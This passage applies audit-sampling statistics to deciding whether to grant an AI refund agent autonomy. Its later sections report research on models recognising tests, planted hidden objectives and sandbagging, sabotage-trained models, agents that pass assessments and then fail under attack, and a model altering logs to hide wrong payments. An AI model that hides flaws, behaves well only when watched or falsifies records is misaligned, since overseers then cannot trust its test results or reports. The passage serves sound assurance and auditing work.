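The assessor draws from the agent's proposals in the supervised months, taking those that passed the payment cap and the order match, as they stood before the clerk changed anything. At a tolerable rate of 0.5% and an allowable risk of 10%, the formula gives 460 clean trials. If nobody had tested the safeguards, the allowable risk would be 5% and the sample 598. Bringing back the warehouse comparison, which misses 30% of material failures, would cut the 460 to 220. (Whether claims made under supervision resemble later ones is a separate problem that no sample size solves.)

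These figures assume that the assessor finds no wrong payments. If the assessor finds one, the number of trials needed rises from 598 to 947 for 95% confidence, and from 460 to 777 for 90% confidence. For a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence, GS and colleagues give 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which covers audits of US government agencies, explains the same effect in dollars. Even when a sample contains no errors, the auditor includes an allowance for sampling risk, called basic precision, because all the errors could be in payments that weren't drawn. For the retailer, 598 clean trials leave a basic precision of $25,000, exactly the tolerable amount. Each error found then raises the possible total by its projection onto the rest of the money plus a further allowance for sampling risk.

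Suppose one of the 598 refunds was $50 when it should have been $40, so a fifth of it was wrong. Projecting this error adds about $1,700 and the extra allowance adds about $1,300, which brings the upper limit to $28,000. If the whole refund was wrong, the limit is about $40,000. Both limits are below the $50,000 that counts as material, but either result fails the test.

Missing records also matter in a zero-failure plan. If a customer's photo of the broken vase has disappeared, the assessor can't skip that refund and draw another. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor may leave an item unexamined only if counting it as wrong would not change the conclusion. In a zero-failure plan, a single wrong refund would change it, so the assessor has to find other evidence.

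A failure is also evidence about the earlier ratings. If the sample includes duplicate refunds, which the order match was supposed to block, then the 50% control risk is wrong, and so is the sample size based on it.

### Why stricter limits cost so much

Sample size depends on the logarithm of the allowable risk but is inversely proportional to the tolerable harm rate. Cutting the retailer's accepted audit risk by a factor of ten, from 5% to 0.5%, only doubles the sample, from 460 to 919. Cutting the tolerable harm rate by the same factor, from 0.5% to 0.05%, multiplies the original sample by ten, to 4,605.

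For the same reason, good safeguards reduce testing less than one might expect. Safeguards that stop half of all material failures reduce the sample from 598 to 460 payments, or by 23%. Halving control risk again removes another 138 payments. Under the stricter limit, the safeguards would have to stop about 94% of material failures to bring the sample from 4,605 back to 460, and the assessor would need evidence for that figure. Safeguards are valuable mainly because they prevent losses, which also makes a clean sample more likely.

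| Tolerable failure rate | 90% confidence, no failures | 95% confidence, no failures | 95% confidence, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 0.001% | about 230,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 2.3 million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

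The refund agent handles 100,000 refunds a month. To show that its error rate is below one in a million, the retailer would have to re-examine every refund for two and a half years and find no errors.

### Allowing for a few failures

The smallest sample is often a poor choice, because a zero-failure test rejects many agents that are good enough. An agent that gets 0.1% of the money wrong, a fifth of the retailer's limit, has only a 55% chance of producing 598 clean trials. An agent that gets 0.4% wrong, which is also within the limit, has a 9% chance.

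A larger test that allows some failures is better at separating good agents from bad ones. With about 1,550 trials and up to three failures allowed, an agent at the 0.5% limit still passes only 5% of the time, but one with a 0.1% failure rate passes 93% of the time.

Whether this is worth paying for depends on the benefit of granting the autonomy. In the earlier example, the agent had a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the grant would save $90,000 if the agent was safe and lose $270,000 if it wasn't. Suppose that a safe agent has a rate of 0.1%, an unsafe one has a rate of 0.5%, and re-examining one refund costs $20.

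| Test | Chance that the safe agent passes | Value of the test | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 598 trials, no failures allowed | 55% | $19,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| 1,550 trials, three failures allowed | 93% | $46,000 | $31,000 | $15,000 |

The larger test costs more than twice as much and still leaves the retailer better off, but the assessor has to choose the number of permitted failures before looking at the results.

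### Large items and separate groups

Sampling suits payments that matter only when added together. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should individually examine any item for which sampling risk is not justified, such as one that could reach the tolerable misstatement by itself. No refund under $200 comes close to $25,000, but a bulk payment run could exceed it in seconds. If the agent's credentials still permit bulk runs, the assessor should examine every one it has started. If it has never started one, the 598 clean refunds provide no evidence about what a bulk run would do.

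Examining only the largest items is also the best strategy for an auditor who wants no uncertainty (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*). The auditor works down from the largest transaction and stops when the unexamined transactions total less than the permitted error. The retailer would have to check $4,975,000 of the $5 million this way. Accepting a 5% risk reduces the job to a few hundred refunds.

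Auditors can also use stratified sampling, where they divide the population into groups of similar items and sample each group separately. They might group items by value or by the controls that apply to them. Suppose $3 million of the monthly refunds are for cancelled orders, where a program can compare every payment with the order record. The other $2 million are for damaged or returned goods, where a person has to judge the claim. If the assessor runs the program on the whole first group and finds no errors, all of the tolerable $25,000 can be applied to the second group. That is 1.25% of the second group's value, so 95% confidence requires 239 clean trials instead of 598.

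If the program finds $5,000 of errors, the second group's limit drops to $20,000, or 1%, and the sample rises to 299. The assessor should use the 5% allowable risk here, not 10%, because the program repeats much of what the order match does, and using 10% would count the same protection twice.

Dividing the refunds into groups reduces the zero-failure sample only if the assessor knows something about one of the groups. Without that knowledge, an assessor who sampled the second group more heavily could miss errors in the first.

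### Stopping early

An assessor who stops testing after 300 refunds without a failure can be only 78% confident that the agent's failure rate is below 0.5%.

Extending a test after a bad result gives an unsafe agent a second chance to pass, much as repeating a failed test does. Suppose the assessor plans 598 trials, finds one failure, and extends the test to 947 trials, the number required when one failure is allowed. Each plan alone would pass an agent with a failure rate at the 0.5% limit no more than 5% of the time, but extending the first plan into the second passes it 7.6% of the time. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) states the general rule that looking at the data partway through and deciding whether to continue invalidates the usual error guarantees.

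A sequential test allows for these repeated looks. The statistician Abraham Wald's version, from the 1940s, keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis explains the results than another, and stops when the score reaches an upper or lower boundary. For the refund agent, the two hypotheses could be error rates of 0.1% and 0.5%. Under boundaries designed to pass about 5% of unsafe agents and reject at most about 10% of safe ones, the rules are:

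- The agent passes after 721 clean trials in a row.
- Each failure adds about 400 to the clean trials it needs.
- Two failures within roughly the first 240 trials end the test, and the agent fails.

A perfect agent needs more trials under the sequential test than the 598 of the simplest plan, because the sequential test also has to allow occasional failures. But the sequential test needs only about 1,060 trials on average if the agent's failure rate is 0.1% and about 630 if it is 0.5%, while the fixed plan that allows three failures needs 1,550 in both cases.

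*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's sequential test to a question that takes fewer trials to answer, whether an update has reduced an agent's success rate from 90% to 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109. Wald's test needs an average of about 52 if the success rate is still 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%, so it is well suited to checks that a company repeats after every update.

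Wald's test still requires the assessor to fix the stopping rule beforehand (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*). Newer methods give results that hold whenever, and for whatever reason, the assessor stops. Shekhar and colleagues built one for financial audits that samples transactions in proportion to their monetary value. It works like a game in which the assessor bets against a claim, such as that exactly 0.5% of the money is wrong. If the claim is true, the game is fair, and the chance that the assessor's stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The assessor can therefore reject the claim if the stake does grow that much, however often they have checked the results. The method can also use an AI system's guesses about which transactions are wrong, and it gradually stops using them if they prove useless.

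Holmes and Walker instead start from an ordinary fixed-size test. After each result, they calculate the probability that the full test would reject the hypothesis that the agent is unsafe, assuming the remaining results came from an unsafe agent. The assessor can stop once that probability is high enough. For a manager with a launch date, any of these methods is better than a fixed plan that people will be tempted to depart from.

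### Tasks with several steps

So far each trial has been a complete action. Some of the worst failures take several steps, and testers rarely see an agent complete them all, so they often divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one and see whether it gets any further. Failure is the reassuring result in this kind of test, and Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* what it means if the agent fails every time.

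One reanalysis uses a published test in which two Google models failed ten times at each of four milestones. It calculates how many attempts an agent could make in real use before the chance that it completes the whole task exceeds 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the limit from the same 40 results is only 10 attempts.

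The gap arises because the risk grows faster with the number of attempts when failures don't erase progress. Let p be the chance of passing any one milestone and B the number of attempts. When both p and the overall risk are small, the chance of completing all four milestones is about B × p⁴ if failures erase progress, and about (B × p)⁴ / 24 if they don't. Doubling the attempts therefore doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

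A fraudster who wants the refund agent to make a bulk payment run may need it to accept a hidden instruction, assemble a list of accounts and then submit the list. If the agent keeps notes between complaints, the fraudster can get through some of these steps one day and continue the next. Clearing the agent's workspace after each complaint prevents this. It could make the same test results cover many more attempts, and it costs much less than more testing.

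The calculation assumes that the success rate measured from a prepared state is at least as high as the agent's chance of success in real use, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this assumption, which fails when success at different steps has a shared cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent has a flaw that makes two steps both succeed, and that without it neither ever does. Each step succeeds 1% of the time on average, so multiplying gives 0.01% for the pair, but the true figure is 1%. The calculation also excludes shortcuts that skip a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research that found milestone tests can understate how often agents complete the whole task, so 169 holds only under these assumptions and is not a safe allowance.

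### Who sets the acceptable rate

Every sample size above depends on a tolerable failure rate that someone has to choose. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose separating this choice from the testing. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the system must handle. The developer would then run a statistical test, with a sample size anyone could calculate in advance, and the system would pass only if the test's upper bound on its failure rate was no higher than the authority's figure. Levy and Perl compare the authority's decision to setting a speed limit, which also accepts some accidents in return for mobility. They argue that engineers can't derive such a number and that developers shouldn't choose it.

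The proposal's second stage is less convincing for agents. Its test slightly alters an input many times and measures how confident the system is in its strongest wrong answer. The test assumes that these scores follow a normal distribution, but for language models this assumption often fails when the alterations are typing errors. In one comparison the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but the formal guarantee depends on the assumption. An agent that takes a series of actions may not produce a suitable score.

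The test also uses Hoeffding's inequality, a very general bound that Levy and Perl acknowledge is conservative. Used alone on pass-or-fail results, it would require nearly 60,000 trials without a failure to support a 0.5% limit at 95% confidence, about a hundred times the 598 required by the exact formula. The certificate excludes deliberate attacks and unfamiliar inputs, so it would not cover fraudsters who target the refund agent. The paper's case study, an automatic braking system, is a proof of concept with no results from a real vehicle. It also borrows aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, which is far stricter than such sampling could support.

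Separating the two stages makes sense even without the rest, and the retailer can do it by having the finance director, rather than the agent's manager, set the 0.5% limit. The retailer bears most of the cost of wrong payments, so it is entitled to decide how many to accept. It has a weaker claim to set the limit on wrongful refusals, because customers bear that loss and had no say in setting it.

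## Why a clean test record can mislead

Suppose the assessor re-examines 598 refunds and finds nothing wrong. The formula gives 95% confidence that less than 0.5% of the money was wrongly refunded, but only if the assessor would have recognised a wrong refund. If dishonest customers send convincing photos of damage, the assessor could re-examine all of a month's 100,000 refunds and pass every one.

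This is nonsampling risk, which a larger sample does not reduce. According to the PCAOB's sampling standard, it can arise when an auditor chooses a procedure that cannot find the error, or reads a document that contains the error without noticing it.

The version of the standard in force until December 15, 2026 assumes that a well-run audit firm can make this risk negligible, which may be reasonable for invoices. Auditors know from long experience what a correct invoice looks like, and an invoice doesn't change when someone checks it. Neither advantage is guaranteed with an AI agent. OpenAI expanded the caveats in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after releasing it, to stress that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

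### Test tasks unlike real use

Testers often invent tasks because real ones are private or too rare. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how realistic such tasks are. They used Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model makes up a situation and tests how another responds. An AI judge then compared a test transcript with a real one and had to pick which was real. It picked the test transcript in only 4.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

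Giving Petri real instructions, tool definitions and code raised this figure to 32.8%. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the figure stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting that scenario raised it to 15%, so the main problem there was that the story was implausible.

The more realistic tests did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on its coding tasks. So an unrealistic test can still give the right answer, though Kissane and colleagues warn that the result may differ for other models and tasks.

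The retailer can run the same check by mixing invented complaints with real ones and asking a clerk to sort them. If the clerk can easily tell them apart, the agent may be able to as well. Testing the agent on real complaints is better still. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

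### Trials with the failures removed

The refund agent's sample consists of real complaints, but a clerk supervised its work. Examining the agent's proposals instead of the final payments removes the effect of the clerk's corrections, though it doesn't help with claims the clerk took over before the agent proposed anything.

Suppose the clerk takes over the hardest 3% of complaints. The agent gets 0.3% of the others wrong, and would have got 20% of the hard ones wrong. The error rate in its proposals is 0.3%, which is within the retailer's limit, but it would be about 0.9% if the agent handled every complaint alone. The assessor can detect this by comparing the number of complaints received with the number of proposals in the log. If any proposals are missing, the agent should process those complaints in a test copy of the system.

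Software safeguards can make a record look better in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases. According to OpenAI, it was running without the safeguards that customers get. A log from the product with those safeguards could look much better, but it would be poor evidence for a company that plans to switch some of them off.

### Graders that miss harm

In January 2026, Anthropic tested whether its pre-release checks would find a model that sabotages the company (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The researchers trained three versions of Claude to do things like delete data and break code, and added two benign versions. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and Bowman, who had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, classified all five correctly.

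Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three models. Its summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall reports on the other two models left it out. Those models' average scores didn't stand out either, because even the benign versions often misbehaved in smaller ways. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An assessor who does this and finds something serious that the overall report omits should stop relying on that report.

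Planting known errors in the sample shows how many the grader misses. If a grader overlooks 20% of wrong refunds at random, the risk of passing an agent with an error rate at the 0.5% limit after 598 trials rises from 5% to about 9%. Increasing the sample to 748 brings the risk back to 5%. But if the grader misses every false damage claim and catches everything else, no sample size will reveal them.

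### Failures nobody thought to test

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI designed the test that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 48% of the time, so no earlier test record could have included it. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after unexpected incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

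A tester can estimate how often unknown kinds of failure will appear without being able to list them. The method comes from counting species. If a birdwatcher has seen 1,000 birds, and 50 of them were each the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%. Similarly, if many kinds of failure have occurred only once in testing, other kinds will probably appear later.

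*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a stopping rule. After each trial, an algorithm calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure. The tester can stop as soon as the limit is low enough. At 95% confidence, the true chance stays below the limit throughout testing, so checking after every trial does not weaken the guarantee.

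In a test on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had found 538 kinds of failure, the algorithm needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%. A version that used an AI grader and had people recheck some of the grader's labels needed only 896 correct labels, but 8,943 sessions.

The guarantee has three main assumptions:

- The test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the agent will face, or differ from them in a known way.
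- The failure labels are correct, or people recheck a random share of them.
- The definition of a "new" failure matches what the developer can handle.

The last one is easy to get wrong. If the retailer treats "wrong amount" as a single kind of failure, one $10 overpayment makes every later overpayment count as known, even one with a different cause. The approach also makes sense only if the developer can fix or contain the failures it has seen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the limit covers how often new failures occur, not how much damage they do. A flaw that could empty the retailer's account might be too rare to affect the limit.

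### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues demonstrated it in leading models in 2025, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). A model with this ability may behave well because it has recognised the test.

Testers often check whether a model suspects it is being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found signs that the model was treating the situation as a possible test in about 29% of transcripts, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card. Clear internal signs appeared in 6.8% of all conversation turns, but the model had such signs and also put the suspicion into words in only 0.3% of all turns. Searching the text would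 have missed more than nine in ten of the turns with clear internal signs.

Other results vary by model and method. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often recognized that it was being tested.

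The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of several open models, and another in which similar changes affected how often models took covert actions. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic noted that these signals might also help the model recognise misuse in real life, in which case the test would not have overstated its safety.

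Training can make the problem harder to see. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly, the models did so less often but also became more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the tests.

Modest average effects are only partly reassuring. An agent that gets 0.3% of refunds wrong in tests and 0.6% in real use behaves almost the same in both, but its error rate in real use exceeds the retailer's limit. Averages over ordinary models are also weak evidence about a model that does hide something.

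An assessor can check whether an agent behaves differently when it detects a test by giving it the same complaints with and without signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User 12". A difference in the agent's decisions is a clear warning. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the agent may be responding to some other clue present in both versions.

The refund agent is less exposed to this problem than a model in a laboratory, because its sample comes from real work. But its instructions may mention that a clerk reviews every payment, so the assessor should run some complaints with the exact instructions the agent will have when it works alone, and intercept the payments.

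### Auditing games

Measuring detection risk requires a model with a known flaw, so researchers plant the flaw themselves and ask auditors who haven't been told what it is to find it. They call this an auditing game.

In a 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

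In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI auditor, which succeeded only with tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a broader test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret bias towards Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

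| Game | Auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Four human teams | 3 of 4 |
| The same model, Bricken and colleagues | One AI auditor | 13% of runs |
| | Many AI auditors pooling their findings | 42% |
| 56 models, Sheshadri and colleagues | AI auditor that could only chat | 35.5% |
| | The same auditor with the most useful extra tool | 58.0% |
| Three saboteurs, Treutlein and colleagues | Petri alone | 1 of 3 |
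| | Petri and a human | 3 of 3 |

*AuditBench* scored the auditor generously, counting a success if any of up to ten guesses was right. Even so, the average success rate across tools fell to 22.2% on the hardest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from examples and received the stronger training against confessing. The sabotaging models in the last two rows were easier to detect, since nobody had trained them to hide.

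An auditor's success rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, because an auditor who calls every model dangerous will never miss a dangerous one. For this reason, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, included harmless models designed to look suspicious. Sheshadri and colleagues report that talking to the models was not enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

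These rates don't transfer directly to natural flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to find because narrow training tends to leave visible traces in a model, while a natural flaw may be more diffuse. Auditors in a game also know there may be something to find. On the other hand, most natural flaws have not gone through training designed to conceal them, which may make them easier to find. The researchers chose which flaws to plant, so nobody knows how well those flaws represent the ones that arise by accident.

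There are also very few human results. Even if the teams were independent trials, three successes out of four would be compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The games are most useful for comparing methods and exposing bad ones. If a test can't find a planted flaw, a clean result from it is weak evidence that a real agent has no flaws.

### Attackers who wait for approval

A fraud ring could submit only honest claims while the clerk is watching and start cheating once the retailer approves the grant. The test results would be accurate, but they would come from a period when nobody was attacking.

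Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm such an attacker can do. The attacker may be an outsider who controls what the agent reads, so the agent itself need not be deceptive. Compared with no attack, the expected number of extra failures is at least:

H × (v − p) × c

H is the number of actions after approval that nobody inspects, v is the failure rate during the attack, p is the normal failure rate, and c is the chance that the agent passes the test when nobody attacks it. Suppose the retailer uses the 1,550-trial plan, which an agent with a 0.1% failure rate passes 93% of the time. If the attack raises the rate to 2%, it would cause, on average, about 5,300 extra wrong refunds among the 300,000 in the three-month grant, costing $265,000.

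A larger sample doesn't reduce this figure. The figure depends on the test only through c, so a test can lower it only by rejecting more good agents.

The result holds only if the attacker can see when approval happens, approval is final, inspection then stops, and the attacker still has access. The agent's behaviour before approval must also look exactly as it would without an attacker. In simulated banking tasks, all 48 agents passed the assessment. When attacks were switched on afterwards, security violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks, and in none of the 191 tasks without attacks.

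Keeping the approval secret may not help much. Before each task, Singh gave an AI attacker only a hint that was right 80% of the time. On average, the attacker put the chance that the assessment was over at 7% while the assessment was still running and 74% afterwards.

Continued inspection helps more. In another experiment, a monitor kept checking results and could permanently stop the agent. Violations fell from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score. Part of the drop came from stopping the agent, which completed only about half its tasks. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack. But it needs trustworthy reports of each outcome, and it can't undo harm that happens before the alarm.

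### The comparison with fraud

Auditors face the same difficulty with fraud. ISA 240, the international standard on the subject, states that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, because people who commit fraud try to conceal it, for example by forging documents or agreeing on a false story. An auditor who checks a payment against a forged invoice will find that they match.

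Singh draws a similar comparison with cars fitted with "defeat devices", which met emissions limits during official tests and exceeded them on the road. The manufacturer arranged that deception, but with an AI agent the concealment could come from an outside attacker, a manager who selects the records, or the model's own behaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests without detection when instructed to, though OpenAI's other tests suggest that the model is less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules.

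Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor who discovers fraud must ordinarily consider wider implications than one who discovers an error. The retailer needs to make the same distinction. If the agent pays a wrong refund by mistake, the assessor adds one failure to the count. If it pays a wrong refund and alters the log to make the payment look correct, the other clean results lose much of their value, because the agent may have altered those records too.

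### A limit that more testing cannot lower

Suppose a material failure is present and there is a chance h that the tests would miss it however many refunds the assessor examined. If the tests are capable of finding it, there is still a sampling risk s that it doesn't show up in the sample. Then:

Detection risk = h + (1 − h) × s

If h is 25%, detection risk can't fall below 25%. The table applies this minimum to the refund agent, with inherent risk at 100%, control risk at 50% and a tolerable failure rate of 0.5%.

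| Clean trials | Sampling risk | Detection risk | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 10% | 32.5% | 16.3% |
| 598 | 5% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 919 | 1% | 25.8% | 12.9% |
| 4,605 | Almost 0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |

The retailer chose 460 trials to bring audit risk down to 5%, but the actual risk is more than three times that. Ten times as many trials would reduce it only to 12.5%. But if safeguards stopped 85% of material failures instead of 50%, 439 clean trials would be enough to reach 5%.

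The 25% is an illustration, chosen to match the one team in four that failed in Anthropic's game. The calculation applies it to every material failure, which is probably too pessimistic for an agent whose failures are mostly ordinary mistakes. If only a fifth of material failures were of a kind that the tests miss 25% of the time, the lowest possible detection risk would be 5%. But the one-fifth share is also a guess, and it could rise quickly once fraudsters learn that the clerk has gone.

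To lower h, the assessor needs a different kind of test. A second AI grader may not help if it runs on the same model as the agent and makes the same mistakes. For false damage claims, the retailer could ask a random sample of customers to send the broken item back. Examining 50 returned vases could reveal fraud that thousands of photos would not.

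## Whether the three risks can be multiplied

The refund agent's planned audit risk of 5% is the product of three estimates: an inherent risk of 100%, a control risk of 50% and a detection risk of 10%. Auditing researchers have two main objections to this calculation. First, a failure that gets past one check may be more likely than other failures to get past the next, in which case multiplying separate estimates gives the wrong result. Second, even a correct result is not the probability that an approved agent is unsafe.

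### The exact formula

Let M be the event that a material failure would occur without safeguards, S the event that the safeguards miss it, and T the event that the assessor's tests miss it too. The chance of all three is:

P(M and S and T) = P(M) × P(S | M) × P(T | M and S)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula holds whether or not the events are independent. Its last factor is the chance that the tests miss a failure that has got past the safeguards. An assessor who instead uses the tests' miss rate for failures in general assumes the two rates are the same.

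According to Prinsloo, Cushing and Loebbecke argued in 1983 that the three risks are often not independent. An auditor who compares this year's figures with last year's assumes that last year's were right and that nobody has adjusted this year's to match. Both assumptions are reasonable only if the company's controls are good. Bad controls therefore make an error more likely to survive and weaken one of the tests meant to find it.

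Inherent risk is also hard to separate from controls. Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, describes a worker who checks airline passengers for guns. The worker might be able to estimate how often a plane leaves with a gun on board, but not how many passengers would bring guns if nobody checked, because the worker has never seen that happen. Passengers also behave differently because they expect a check. Kinney therefore preferred a single estimate of the risk that an error occurs and gets past the controls. The retailer can estimate this risk from the agent's proposals that passed the payment cap and the order match, although claimants may behave differently once the clerk has gone.

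A further problem, raised by Kinney in 1989 and also described by Prinsloo, is that the formula covers only audits in which every check looks clean. An auditor who sees a warning sign often does more work and then accepts the accounts, sometimes wrongly, and the formula leaves out those cases. Aldersley, defending the model, replied that auditors who suspect a misstatement find and correct it. That assumption is too optimistic for the refund agent, which could be unsafe and still pass an extended test.

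### How auditors rate the risks in practice

In a 1993 study that Prinsloo reviews, Waller looked for dependence between inherent risk and control risk in about 5,000 risk assessments, each for a single assertion, from 215 audits by KPMG Peat Marwick. He found no significant association between the two ratings.

This is weak evidence that the risks are independent. The auditors had usually set control risk at the maximum, probably because that was more efficient than testing the controls, and a rating that rarely changes can't vary with another. They also tended to give every assertion in an account the same rating, even though some assertions contained misstatements more often than others.

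Two later experiments did find dependence. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000), in *The Audit Risk Model*, asked experienced auditors to rate the risks and found that each rating helped to predict the next. Their summary for practitioners, *Research Summary 1* (Journal of Accountancy, 2000), explains why this should happen. If two firms have identical controls, those controls are more likely to miss a material misstatement at the firm more prone to them, so that firm's control risk is higher. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, gave eight cases to 124 senior auditors and managers and found a positive correlation between their ratings of inherent and control risk.

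The experiments suggest that experienced auditors adjust one rating in light of another, as the exact formula requires. It is less clear whether they adjust it by the right amount, since the ratings could also be correlated because auditors counted the same worrying fact twice. In a 1988 study by Daniel, auditors' separate ratings implied an audit risk of 1%, while their intuitive estimate was 5%. A team assessing its first AI agent would probably do worse than experienced auditors.

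### Shared blind spots

Suppose a safeguard and an audit each miss 10% of failures. If we multiply the two rates, 1% of failures would get past both, or 10 in every 1,000. Now suppose half of the safeguard's misses are in blind spots the audit shares, and the audit misses 10% of everything else. Of 1,000 failures, the safeguard misses 100. The audit then misses all 50 in the shared blind spots and 5 of the other 50, so 55 get past both, or 5.5%.

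In this example the audit misses 14.5% of all failures. If it missed only 10%, including the shared blind spots, 5.3% of all failures would still get past both.

The audit misses 55% of the failures that get past the safeguard, so testing it with random planted errors would make it look much better than it is. Anthropic's human testers likewise did worse on the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. The assessor should therefore plant errors that the safeguards are known to let through.

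The refund agent has this problem. Of every 100 material failures, the cap and the order match let through 50, of which 30 come from false damage reports and 20 from misread return rules. The plan assumes that the sample will miss 10% of these 50, or five. But if the assessor judges damage from the same photos as the agent and can't recognise a fake, the sample will miss all 30 failures from false reports and two of the 20 from misread rules, which makes audit risk 32% instead of 5%.

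### AI systems that check each other

An agent, its monitor and its auditor's AI grader may all belong to the same model family. Even if they don't, they may have learned from much of the same text and may rely on the same logs.

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers. Models tended to overrate less accurate models when grading them, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

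Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For n judges with correlation ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For the nine judges this is about 2.2. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many of them shared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between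 human forecasters.

A common remedy is to choose a checker from a different model family. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to tell whether the model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it didn't fall at all.

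The reason is that the overlap depends on accuracy as well as correlation. If two checkers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 10% of wrong refunds, reducing the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both miss the same one from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one checker's miss rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 2.9%. A retailer choosing a second model should therefore consider how many wrong refunds it catches before considering who made it.

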